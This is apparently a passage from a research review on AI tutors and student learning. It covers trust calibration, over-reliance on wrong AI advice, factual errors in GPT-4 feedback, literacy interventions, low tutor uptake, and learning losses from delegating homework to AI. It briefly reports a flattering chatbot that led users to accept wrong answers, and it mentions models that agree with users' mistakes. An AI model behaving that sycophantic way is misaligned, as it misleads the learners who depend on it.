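Some argue that students mistake ease for understanding, so they will rate a tutor highly for smooth conversation and immediate answers, even if these remove the struggle that learning requires. A tutor that is always available also makes it easier to put off studying until the night before an exam.

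Each step is plausible, and the physics experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues shows that students can rate the less effective of two methods higher. But the argument depends on students liking a tutor mainly because it spares them effort. They may also like clear explanations, correct answers and patience, which probably help them learn. Whether higher-rated tutors teach less depends on whether the available tutors differ more in how much effort they spare students or in these other qualities.

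Kobler and colleagues' evidence is weaker than the argument. They used LLMs to score 500 conversations between university students and five AI tools. One tool was an unrestricted assistant for a computer science course, and the other four had instructions to guide students rather than just answer. Students were mainly seeking answers in 92 percent of conversations with the unrestricted assistant and 66.5 percent of those with the guiding tools. The unrestricted assistant also scored slightly higher on conversational engagement (0.713 versus 0.692). Kobler and colleagues call this combination of more answer-seeking and higher engagement an inversion.

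The engagement score is based on things like the number of messages and follow-up questions, so it doesn't measure satisfaction, and asking exploratory questions is not the same as learning. The tools also served different courses, so the students may have had different reasons for using them. Students evidently can have long conversations with a tutor that makes them think. One of the guiding tools, a molecular biology tutor that questioned students before explaining, scored 0.72 on engagement, about the same as the unrestricted assistant, and had the highest share of exploratory questions of the five tools.

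Kobler and colleagues had actual satisfaction ratings for only one set of data, 100 conversations between ChatGPT and students in Korean university writing courses. Satisfaction had a correlation of −0.02 with how exploratory the students' questions were (95 percent interval about −0.22 to 0.18). If more satisfied students tended to ask less exploratory questions, the correlation would be clearly negative. The result suggests that satisfaction reveals little about how students use a tutor, which is a reason not to rely on it but not a reason to prefer tutors that students dislike. All the students used ChatGPT, so the comparison can't show what happens when a developer changes a tutor's features.

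The Turkish school trial did measure learning, and students' ratings of their own exam performance only partly matched it. Students who had practiced with GPT Tutor rated their performance higher than students who had used the other chatbot, and they did do better on the exam. They also rated it higher than students who had used the textbook, who did just as well.

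## Matching trust to a tutor's accuracy

Learners have to decide whether to believe each thing an AI tutor tells them, whatever they think of it overall. Ideally, they would trust an accurate tutor more than an unreliable one and also spot the mistakes either one makes. A learner can do the first perfectly without being able to do the second at all.

### Calibration and discrimination

Trust is calibrated when its level matches how often the tutor is right. Discrimination is the ability to accept the tutor's right answers and reject its wrong ones, case by case. Suppose a tutor gives two learners the same 100 hints, 90 right and 10 wrong.

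| | Emma | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Right hints accepted (of 90) | 81 | 88 |
| Wrong hints accepted (of 10) | 9 | 2 |
| Total accepted | 90 | 90 |
| Over-reliance | 90% | 20% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 2% |

Emma and Felix both accept 90 percent of the hints from a tutor that is right 90 percent of the time, so both are perfectly calibrated. But Emma absorbs more than four times as many errors as Felix. She could have done as well by rejecting one in ten hints at random, without reading them.

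The last two rows of the table come from simple formulas:

- Over-reliance = wrong hints accepted ÷ all wrong hints
- Under-reliance = right hints rejected ÷ all right hints

A learner's discrimination is the percentage of right hints they accept minus the percentage of wrong hints they accept. Emma's is 90 − 90 = 0 points, and Felix's is about 98 − 20 = 78 points.

Emma would do better if she trusted the tutor more. She makes the right decision on 82 hints, accepting 81 right ones and rejecting one wrong one. If she accepted every hint, she would make the right decision on 90. She would gain nine right hints and accept only one more wrong one, which would leave her better off unless a wrong hint does more than nine times as much harm as a right hint does good. Calibration is therefore not a sensible target for someone who can't tell good hints from bad.

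A trust survey can at best show whether learners' trust matches the tutor's accuracy. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how well people use AI, similarly argues that a high or low trust score can't show good judgment by itself. To measure judgment, researchers have to give people a mix of right and wrong output and record what they do with it.

### Learners given right and wrong advice

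In the Python experiment by Pitts and colleagues described earlier, the assistant was wrong about six of the 14 programs. On average, students rejected only 2.4 percent of its correct recommendations (under-reliance) but accepted 86 percent of its wrong ones (over-reliance). Their trust was badly calibrated, because they accepted about 93 percent of all recommendations from an assistant that was right 57 percent of the time. They also discriminated poorly, accepting correct recommendations only about 12 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

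These figures are slightly rough because a student counted as accepting a recommendation whenever their final answer matched it. A student who ignored the assistant and solved the program alone would count as accepting good advice.

Pitts and colleagues also calculated appropriate reliance, the share of all recommendations that a student handled correctly. The average was 61.8 percent, not much better than the 57.1 percent a student would get by accepting everything. Like accuracy on the task, this measure depends on how often the tutor is right. If the tutor had been right 90 percent of the time, and students had accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as they did in the study, they would have scored 89 percent without being any better at spotting errors.

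Students who trusted the assistant more had lower appropriate reliance, with a correlation of −0.42. The decline was steepest between low and moderate trust, and appropriate reliance did not peak at a middle level of trust. But students rated their trust afterward, so those who caught the assistant's mistakes may have given lower ratings as a result.

Pitts and colleagues found that the negative link between trust and appropriate reliance was stronger among students who rated their AI literacy higher or who enjoyed effortful thinking more, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. One might expect trust to do these students less harm. Among students whose trust was one standard deviation (SD) below average, an extra SD of self-rated AI literacy went with about 2 points more appropriate reliance. Among those whose trust was one SD above average, AI literacy was not linked to appropriate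 reliance. The pattern for need for cognition was similar.

Pitts and colleagues suggest that even reflective students may stop checking once they trust a system. Alternatively, students who know more about AI may be quicker to lower their ratings when they catch it making mistakes. But 2 points is only about a quarter of one problem out of 14. The researchers tested four traits, and neither of these two results (p = .014 and .040) would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

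Trust looks less harmful in a study where some people benefited more visibly from the AI being right. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 adults answered six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of its suggestions were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use another AI, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

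When the chatbot was right, people with one SD more trust in chatbots had about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly (coefficient 0.54, p = .005), but when it was wrong, they had about 0.7 times the odds (−0.37, p = .028). Over all the questions, the two effects canceled out. If the chatbot had been right nine times in ten, the more trusting people would probably have done better overall, though they would still have been worse at resisting its errors. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, describes Wharton School research that found the same pattern, in which adopting AI answers helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

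Distrust did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones either. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. People who thought a question was too hard for it did better when its answer was wrong, worse when its answer was right, and slightly worse overall. By contrast, people who rated their knowledge of chatbots higher did better when the chatbot was wrong and did not do clearly worse when it was right.

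Participants could check answers online, but visiting ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy, although consulting another AI did. Of the 199 participants, 82 looked at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so checking might help more when a student looks up a formula in a textbook.

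Yazan and colleagues also randomly gave some participants a warmer chatbot, which used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" These participants agreed with wrong answers more often (p = .030), although their accuracy on those questions was not clearly lower.

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for quizzes, seems to show that under-reliance is a bigger problem than over-reliance. Students ignored correct advice and got the question wrong in 14.6 percent of about 315 attempts, and they followed incorrect advice in only 4.1 percent (13 attempts). The paper concludes that students did not over-rely on AI.

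That conclusion uses the wrong denominator. The 4.1 percent is a share of all attempts, but over-reliance is a share of the cases where the advice was wrong. If ChatGPT gave wrong advice only 15 times and students followed it 13 of those times, their over-reliance rate would be 87 percent, about the same as in the Python experiment.

### Errors that novices miss

Researchers had planted most of the errors in these experiments. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, studied the errors an LLM made by itself. In January 2024, 70 students at the University of Munich took a mock exam in introductory statistics and received feedback from GPT-4, which had the lecturer's solutions. The researchers checked all 2,389 pieces of feedback and found at least one error in 167 (7 percent).

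GPT-4 made a mistake in about 11 percent of its feedback on wrong answers but in less than 3 percent of its feedback on right ones, so the students who most needed correcting were the most likely to get faulty feedback. The table shows the most common errors.

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Used an earlier table of data instead of the new one | 34 |
| Treated a yes-or-no variable (any children in the household) as a number of children | 30 |
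| Showed one formula for the chi-squared statistic but explained another | 14 |
| Marked "0.3021 euros" wrong because the solution said "30 cents" | 10 |
| Confused ordered categories with unordered ones | 8 |
| Failed to explain which correlation measure suits ordered categories | 6 |

Herklotz and colleagues divide the tutor's errors into two kinds. Some are easy to notice, such as rejecting 0.3021 euros or bringing birds and fish into a question about cats and dogs. These mostly annoy students and waste their time, though a student who confidently works out what went wrong may learn something. Others are plausible but wrong explanations of a concept, which students may believe.

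The yes-or-no variable shows why the second kind is hard to catch. The exam question compared households that have children with households that don't. An explanation that describes the effect of each additional child would be correct if the variable were the number of children. To object, a student has to remember how the exam defined the variable and know why that changes the interpretation. The question was testing that understanding, and most of the students who saw faulty feedback had just got it wrong.

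Novices often have to judge an explanation by how it sounds, and LLMs write fluently whether or not they are right. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) cites a study of beginner programmers in which stronger students could ignore an AI's poor suggestions, while struggling students could be misled further. Herklotz and colleagues add that students are probably not used to getting false information in class.

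They did not test which errors students noticed, so their two categories are a reasonable guess. In a survey at the end of the course, 93 percent of respondents who had taken the mock exam rated the feedback as useful. These respondents may well have been right, since 93 percent of the feedback was free of errors, but their ratings do not show where the errors were.

People often miss errors even when they sense that something is wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026) tested LLMs that ask users clarifying questions. Participants who were not asked these questions said they had noticed the specific problem in 50 percent of faulty responses, but they named it in only 38 percent when requesting changes. The questions did not clearly change either figure overall. However, participants who were asked questions failed to report errors close to the subject of a question more often than other errors. Perhaps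 being asked about something made them assume that the LLM had handled it.

Wrongly telling a student that their answer is correct may be the most harmful error of all. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research showing that this kind of feedback hurts students because they find it harder to detect. A student whose right answer is marked wrong will probably look again, whereas one whose wrong answer is marked right has no reason to. (A later section covers models that learn to agree with users' mistakes.)

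Current models would make far fewer errors than GPT-4 did on an introductory exam. But as errors become rarer, students have less reason to look for them and less practice finding them, so over-reliance could rise even as the total harm falls.

### Warnings and stated uncertainty

The easiest remedy is to tell learners that the tutor makes mistakes. A warning that applies equally to every hint can improve calibration by giving learners a reason to accept fewer hints, but it doesn't help them decide which ones to reject, so it may not improve discrimination.

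*Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from the German research center TRR 318, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. People classified geometric shapes with help from an AI whose advice got worse during the experiment. Urging them to be skeptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

More specific warnings may work better. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites an experiment in which a short written warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. Unlike a general call for skepticism, this warning gave people a clue about when to be skeptical.

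Some of the software engineering students interviewed for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) knew that AI could give them wrong information and relied on it anyway. The study suggests that it may be better to withhold AI from students until they have the knowledge a project requires, because otherwise they have nothing to base their judgment on.

A tutor could instead say when it is unsure. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people were less likely to accept wrong answers that began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the wording. It also reports that explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions, while citing sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

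A tutor's stated uncertainty can help learners tell right hints from wrong ones only if the tutor tends to be unsure when it is wrong. Suppose a tutor gives 90 right hints and 10 wrong ones, marks 20 of the 100 as doubtful, and a learner rejects exactly those 20. If they include 8 of the wrong hints, the learner accepts 78 right hints and 2 wrong ones. If the tutor's doubts are random, the 20 will include only about 2 wrong hints, and the learner will accept about 72 right hints and 8 wrong ones. Developers should check how well a tutor's doubts match its mistakes before showing those doubts to learners.

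### Lessons about AI and practice with errors

AI literacy lessons teach students how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them. Puppart and Aru tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. A randomly chosen group spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The others read only a brief introduction. Everyone then solved eight math puzzles. Each puzzle came with an answer from ChatGPT that students could accept or reject, and four of the eight answers were wrong.

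Over-reliance was 48.7 percent with the lesson and 55.9 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under-reliance was 36.8 percent with the lesson and 19.1 percent without it, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them better at judging its answers. But because there were so few students, the 95 percent interval for the change in over-reliance is wide, from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13, so the lesson could still have reduced over-reliance.

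Two other results suggest that suspicion has limited value. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones. Of the 69 times that students rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT, they found the right answer themselves only 22 times.

A longer and more practical lesson did somewhat better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how LLMs fail, discussed flawed answers, and practiced predicting whether a prompt would work and revising it if it didn't. Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who hadn't attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

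Pupils who had attended accepted 51.5 percent of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7 percent for the others. Both groups accepted good prompts at nearly the same rate. After accepting a poor prompt, pupils who had attended asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. They also scored 11.4 out of 20 on the problems, compared with 10.3, but the chatbot was still available.

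It is less clear that the workshop made pupils better at distinguishing good prompts from poor ones. Clerc and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in this ability (p = .150). They suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they had already noticed. The school assigned whole classes to the groups according to their timetables, so the groups may also have differed in science ability. Pupils' answers to a questionnaire that included questions about trust and usefulness had a correlation of 0.01 with their scores.

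*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* proposes more deliberate practice, in which students repeatedly use tests, documentation and measurements to check output that is correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, or right for the wrong reason. This makes sense because it would directly train students to tell good output from bad, but the paper reports no measured effect. The French workshop included some practice of this kind alongside much else, so we can't tell from it how much the practice contributed.

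Seeing errors is probably not enough for students to match their trust to a tutor's accuracy. Students in the Python experiment received six wrong recommendations in one session and still accepted most of them. A teacher who shows students plausible errors would need to reveal and explain them afterward, or some students would leave believing them.

### Making students give reasons

The largest measured improvement in students' ability to tell good AI advice from bad comes from asking them to justify their decisions. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this in *Think Before You Accept* with 129 students in a data science course at an American university. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. Four were sound, and the others cited a made-up or misapplied theory, recommended irrelevant data, misinterpreted possible results,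 or proposed an unsuitable structure.

All the students saw a notice that AI-generated content can include mistakes, and had to accept or reject each suggestion separately. A randomly chosen half also had to write a brief reason each time. Students who gave no reasons accepted 65 percent of the flawed suggestions, despite the notice. Those who gave reasons accepted 41 percent, and they accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions than the other group did.

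| Remedy | Right or good items accepted | Wrong or poor items accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons (Tao and colleagues) | 81% → 86% | 65% → 41% | 16 → 45 points |
| Four-minute text (Puppart and Aru) | 80.9% → 63.2% | 55.9% → 48.7% | 25 → 14 points |
| Two-hour workshop (Clerc and colleagues) | 79.2% → 74.4% | 66.7% → 51.5% | 13 → 23 points |

Each cell shows the figure for students without the remedy, then the figure for students with it. The rows are not directly comparable, because students judged writing suggestions in the first, puzzle answers in the second and prompts in the third. But only the written reasons reduced acceptance of bad items without any sign that students had become more suspicious of good ones.

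It is unclear why this worked, because many of the reasons students wrote were poor. They justified accepting flawed suggestions with comments like "worth adding" and "extra evidence always nice". Some rejected a flawed suggestion only because it seemed unnecessary, without identifying what was wrong with it. Having to write anything may have made students read more carefully. Of the students who had to write reasons, 16 percent accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 31 percent of the others. In both groups, the students who accepted everything decided much faster than the rest.

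Tao and colleagues did not test whether students later wrote better proposals without help. Students who have to give reasons every day might also start writing "worth adding" out of habit. Still, accepting 41 percent of flawed suggestions is much better than accepting 65 percent, and a tutor could easily ask students for a reason before they move on.

### Whether calibration is the right goal

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers focus too much on calibrating trust. They give the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI recommends the left path, correctly saying that it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the AI about the path's length, but that did not make taking it a good decision.

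Benk and Sokol borrow decision theory's distinction between small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, and large-world problems, where people may not know all the options, what could happen or even what they want. Calibration requires a fixed question, a correct answer to compare the AI's advice with and a standard that stays the same. Large-world problems often have none of these. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked someone more experienced, and a measure of whether people accept right advice doesn't account for those options. Benk and Sokol would rather have AI help people work out their goals and choose how to make a decision, including whether to use AI at all.

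Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that schools should make calibrated trust an explicit goal. Too much trust exposes people to preventable harm, and too little deprives them of systems that work. To avoid both, people need a reasonably accurate idea of what a system can do and when it is likely to fail, which schools can teach. Haritz and colleagues propose teaching this by having students use, modify and build simple machine-learning models and explain how the models behave, but they have not tested whether this improves calibration.

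The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and much of what a tutor tells a student is well defined. Its answer for a quartile or the output of a Python program is either right or wrong. For such answers, it seems reasonable to want students to believe the tutor when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Knowing when a system fails, as Haritz and colleagues recommend, should also help students tell right answers from wrong ones, which matters more than how much they trust the tutor overall.

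Benk and Sokol do not discuss tutoring, but their argument applies to students' decisions about how to study. A student who is stuck can ask for a hint, ask for the whole solution or keep trying for another ten minutes. There is no answer key for this choice, and the best option may depend on whether they want to finish the homework or pass the exam. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) similarly argues that reliance on AI is a set of different behaviors with different consequences for learning, rather than a quantity to match to the AI's accuracy. A student who accepts everything from a tutor that is never wrong has perfectly calibrated trust, even if they only copy the answers.

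## How trust shapes the use of a tutor

Trust affects learning only by changing what students do. Students who distrust a good tutor may never open it and so learn nothing from it, while students who trust it may open it every day but let it do work they needed to do themselves, and so learn less even if every answer is right.

### Tutors that pupils don't open

Trust matters because a tutor's effect on a school depends on how many pupils use it properly. Suppose a tutor raises the scores of those pupils by 0.3 SD. If they make up 5 percent of the school, the school's average rises by 0.015 SD, which is too little to notice. If they make up half, it rises by 0.15 SD. Getting pupils to log on could therefore achieve more than years spent improving the tutor's explanations.

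The 5 percent figure is realistic. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes the "five-percent problem", education researchers' rule of thumb that only about 5 percent of students use educational software as directed.

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in two randomized trials of an AI reading tutor. District A offered the tutor in after-school programs to pupils in grades 1 to 5, and District B during the school day to pupils in grades 1 to 3. Pupils were supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week for 14 to 31 weeks. The tutor's provider says pupils typically start to benefit at about 30 minutes a week.

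Some pupils worked alone, and others worked in small groups with a human tutor. The tutor encouraged them, fixed technical problems, and began and ended each session with a short conversation, but did not teach reading.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in the trial | 174 | 181 |
| Share of those working alone who never used the AI tutor | 39% | 47% |
| Average weekly use when working alone | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
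| Extra weekly use with a human tutor | 1.0 minute | 4.4 minutes |
| Extra use over the whole trial | 22 minutes | 98 minutes |

Pupils with a human tutor read 71 percent more stories on the platform in District A and 80 percent more in District B, but the baseline numbers were very small. The extra practice came to only 22 minutes in District A and 98 in District B, so it is not surprising that their reading scores did not improve.

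The trials can't show whether the AI tutor teaches reading well, because every pupil had access to it and few used it much. The SCALE Initiative's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* quotes Robinson: "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

### Whether distrust keeps students away

Robinson and colleagues did not measure pupils' trust in the tutor, but their data suggest that distrust was not the main problem. Pupils working alone used the tutor in only four or five weeks on average, and in those weeks they spent about 13 minutes on it in District A and 26 in District B. Most weeks had no visits at all, whereas pupils who logged on and found the tutor untrustworthy would probably have made many short visits.

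Use also varied between sites. At one school, pupils working alone averaged 18 minutes a week. The variation probably had more to do with whether adults handed out the devices and set aside time for them than with how much the six-year-olds trusted the software.

Pupils who never used the tutor tended to have lower reading scores and were more likely to receive special education. Some may have had other support at that time. Others may have avoided the reading program because they found reading unpleasant, which more trust in the program would not have changed.

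University students have other reasons for not using a tutor. For *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built a version of ChatGPT for an econometrics course in Chile and ran two trials with about 300 students. By the midterm exam in the first trial, 51 percent of the control group had used the tutor and 34 percent had never heard of it, so about two-thirds of those who hadn't used it didn't know it existed. At the end of the course, 95 percent of the second trial's control group said they used some AI tool for studying, but 49 percent had used this one, so most of those who hadn't used it were evidently willing to study with AI.

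A tutor called Goblins attracted much more use. About 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona had access to it, and Barshay reports that half of them solved at least two problems a week. Jing Liu, who studied the rollout, suspects that students liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Trust might therefore have increased use, but teachers also chose and assigned problems, and children often do work because it is assigned.

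Students who solved at least two problems a week with Goblins, an AI tutor, scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end math test than similar students who used it less or not at all. They may also have been more motivated, so Goblins may not have caused the difference. Only 6 percent of students used the tutor for half an hour a week.

Students who learn well with a tutor in an experiment may not use it voluntarily. In the Harvard physics experiment described earlier, students learned more from an AI tutor than from active classes, but researchers had scheduled the tutoring sessions and supervised them over Zoom, according to KQED.

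Some students may still avoid a tutor because they distrust it. Researchers could test this directly by giving a random half of students evidence of how accurate their tutor is, then comparing how often the two halves log on. Until someone does this, a school with an unused tutor should probably start by checking whether students know about it and have time to use it.

### When copying a right answer is a failure

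Much of the research on trust in machines concerns decision aids, such as autopilots and diagnostic software, where relying on a correct answer is a success. A driver who follows correct directions from a navigation app reaches the destination. But a trainee taxi driver trying to memorize the city's streets may follow such directions all week and learn very little, because the app is doing what the trainee needs to practice.

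Students who use a tutor are in the same position as the trainee. The usual measures of reliance count every correct hint they accept as a success, whether they studied it or copied it. So students who know exactly how accurate their tutor is, and even reject all of its errors, may still not learn.

This also complicates the case for raising trust. Suppose students who study with a tutor gain 0.3 SD, those who copy from it lose 0.2 SD, and those who ignore it are unaffected. At first, 20 percent of students study with it and nobody copies. The developer then raises students' trust, and the share who use the tutor rises to 80 percent.

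| | Study with it | Copy from it | Ignore it | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 0% | 80% | +0.06 SD |
| After, if new users study | 80% | 0% | 20% | +0.24 SD |
| After, if new users copy | 20% | 60% | 20% | −0.06 SD |

With these numbers, gaining more users helps only if at least 40 percent of them study with the tutor. The real figures will differ between tutors and schools, but a developer who knows only that use has quadrupled can't tell whether students are learning more or less.

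### Programmers who delegated

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how using an AI assistant affects people learning a new skill. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly professionals or freelancers, who had never used the Python library Trio. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full, correct code on request.

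Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group that had used the assistant scored about 4 points lower (0.74 SD) and had not finished the tasks clearly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which was probably good practice.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted those with the assistant by how they used it.

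| What participants did | Number | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
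| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people in the first and last rows all took code from the AI, but those in the last row then tried to understand it. Perhaps copying does little harm if the learner works to understand the code afterward. But two people are far too few to establish this, and someone curious enough to ask follow-up questions might have done well anyway.

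Participants also had good reasons to delegate to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin told them to finish as fast as possible, prompted them to use it, and paid them the same whatever they scored on the quiz. But a student with three assignments due tomorrow has similar incentives.

Participants who had worked without AI reported learning more, and they also scored higher. Students in the Turkish school trial, by contrast, did not notice that they had learned less. The programmers may have judged their learning better because they had just taken a quiz on the library, and they may have known from experience what understanding a new library feels like.

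Other experiments have also found that results depend on how people use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes trials with 1,222 participants, in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes found that the few students who delegated their essays to AI had lost their advantage a week later.

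In all these experiments, people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for solutions may have been less interested in the subject to begin with.

### Homework in a Chinese county

The largest study of delegation, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), used up to 30 months of records on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at ordinary schools in one county in central China. Over that period, the share of students using AI rose from almost zero to about 80 percent.

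The researchers could not assign AI at random, so they compared the change in students' scores after those students started using it with the change over the same months among students who never did. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without AI.

After about six months of AI use, students' homework scores were 18 percent higher, and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 percent. The harm to performance on entrance exams, which cover several years of material, took about two years to reach its full size of 24 percent for high school and 18 percent for college.

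Most of the loss was among the 81 percent of AI users who seemed to be having AI do their homework. They finished it faster than the fastest students without AI and got high marks on it. Users who spent as long on homework as students without AI lost little.

Few of the answers these students copied can have been wrong. Strömberg and colleagues cite tests in which two popular Chinese models answered about 90 percent of school questions correctly. Teaching these students to spot AI's mistakes would therefore have done little to help them.

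Some students may have started using AI because they had stopped caring about school. That could explain some of the fall in their exam scores, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The researchers point out that drops this large almost never happened without AI. Only five students who weren't using it had a fall of more than 20 percent over six months. Users and non-users also had nearly identical scores before the users started.

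The finding that students who kept working were fine is less certain. They had earlier scores similar to those of students who outsourced their homework, but may have been more conscientious. Someone who spends an hour on homework that AI could finish in ten minutes is probably unusual in ways that past exam scores don't capture.

The size of the loss is also hard to believe. Strömberg and colleagues say their 20 percent loss is comparable to the 17 percent fall in the Turkish trial. But the Turkish loss was only about 0.2 standard deviations, while the Chinese loss was 1.4. Part of the difference arises because the Chinese figure averages seven to nine subjects, which makes scores less spread out. On the scale of a single subject, the Chinese loss would be about 0.7 standard deviations. That is still more than three times the Turkish loss, and about as large as the median benefit of older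 intelligent tutoring systems.

Students in the Turkish trial had only four sessions with AI, so a larger loss after months of daily homework with it is plausible. Heavier users also lost more in the Chinese study. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports a fall of about 5 percent for students who used AI for up to an hour a week and 30 percent for those who used it for at least five. It would be wise to see results from another county before relying on these exact figures.

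The harm may not be permanent. The estimated loss after five months of use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent by June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers adapted.

### The Maryland trial

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, seems to offer even better evidence because it reports a randomized trial. The trial included 30 instructors at the University of Maryland and the 2,379 students in their courses. In fall 2025, the university gave half of the instructors a study assistant that used GPT-4o and drew its answers from each course's slides, readings and videos.

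Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the assistant. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, but this difference did not meet the usual standard for statistical significance (p < .10). Students' recorded participation in online quizzes, discussions and assignments was 0.90 SD lower in the same-course comparison. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college.

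Students asked the assistant for information, explanations or solutions in about 73.8 percent of requests, for practice and test preparation in 11.3 percent, and for feedback on their own work in only 0.7 percent. These figures alone don't show that students let the assistant do their thinking or that they got worse grades as a result.

However, only about 15 percent of students with access to the tutor ever used it. According to *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026), about 40 percent of those users had only one session. If users accounted for the whole 0.37 SD loss, they would have lost about 2.5 SD on average (0.37 ÷ 0.15). That would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 percent, which a few questions to a chatbot can't plausibly do.

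The 73.8 percent combines students who wanted a finished solution with students who wanted an explanation, so it doesn't measure delegation either. Most students at Middlebury asked for explanations, with good results. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't directly show whether students were handing over their thinking.

If the loss is real, most of it must have come from something other than use of the assistant. Students may have taken the official tool as permission to use other chatbots they already had access to, or instructors may have put less effort into online activities once the assistant was available.

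Chance could also explain the gap, because the university randomized instructors instead of individual students. With only 15 instructors on each side, a few strict graders could substantially lower one side's average. Suppose instructors' average grades vary with an SD half as large as the SD of students' grades. Chance alone would then produce a gap of at least 0.29 SD about one time in nine, however many students each instructor taught. Liu and colleagues randomized within groups of the same or similar courses, which reduced this problem but could not eliminate it.

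Final grades are also an imperfect measure of what students can do unaided, because they often include homework and participation. A student who skips online discussions may get a lower grade without having learned less.

Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and one of the paper's authors, told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that "we don't have clear findings from the study", and the university has not yet made the assistant more widely available. That seems right. The trial is better evidence that students ignore tutors than that they delegate work to them. It also provides little evidence about tutors that guide students toward an answer, since only two instructors had the assistant's guided mode on at the end of the term.

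### Making students wait

If delegation is the danger, an obvious remedy could be to make students try on their own before they use AI. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested this with 334 university students in Berlin. Students had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another also had an AI tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading. All three groups then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor, and students earned money for each correct answer.

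Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that students who had to wait would learn more than those with unrestricted access. The opposite seems to have happened. Compared with students who had only the textbook, those with unrestricted access scored 0.34 SD higher and those who had to wait scored 0.13 SD higher, though the smaller difference could easily be due to chance. The 0.21 SD gap between the two AI groups is suggestive but not conclusive (p = .066).

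Students with unrestricted access still read the book for almost six minutes on average before sending their first message, and then used the tutor gradually more. The students who had to wait sent a burst of messages as soon as they could. Fischer and colleagues think students benefit from clearing up confusion when it arises. Another possible explanation is that the unrestricted group had ten more minutes with a useful tutor.

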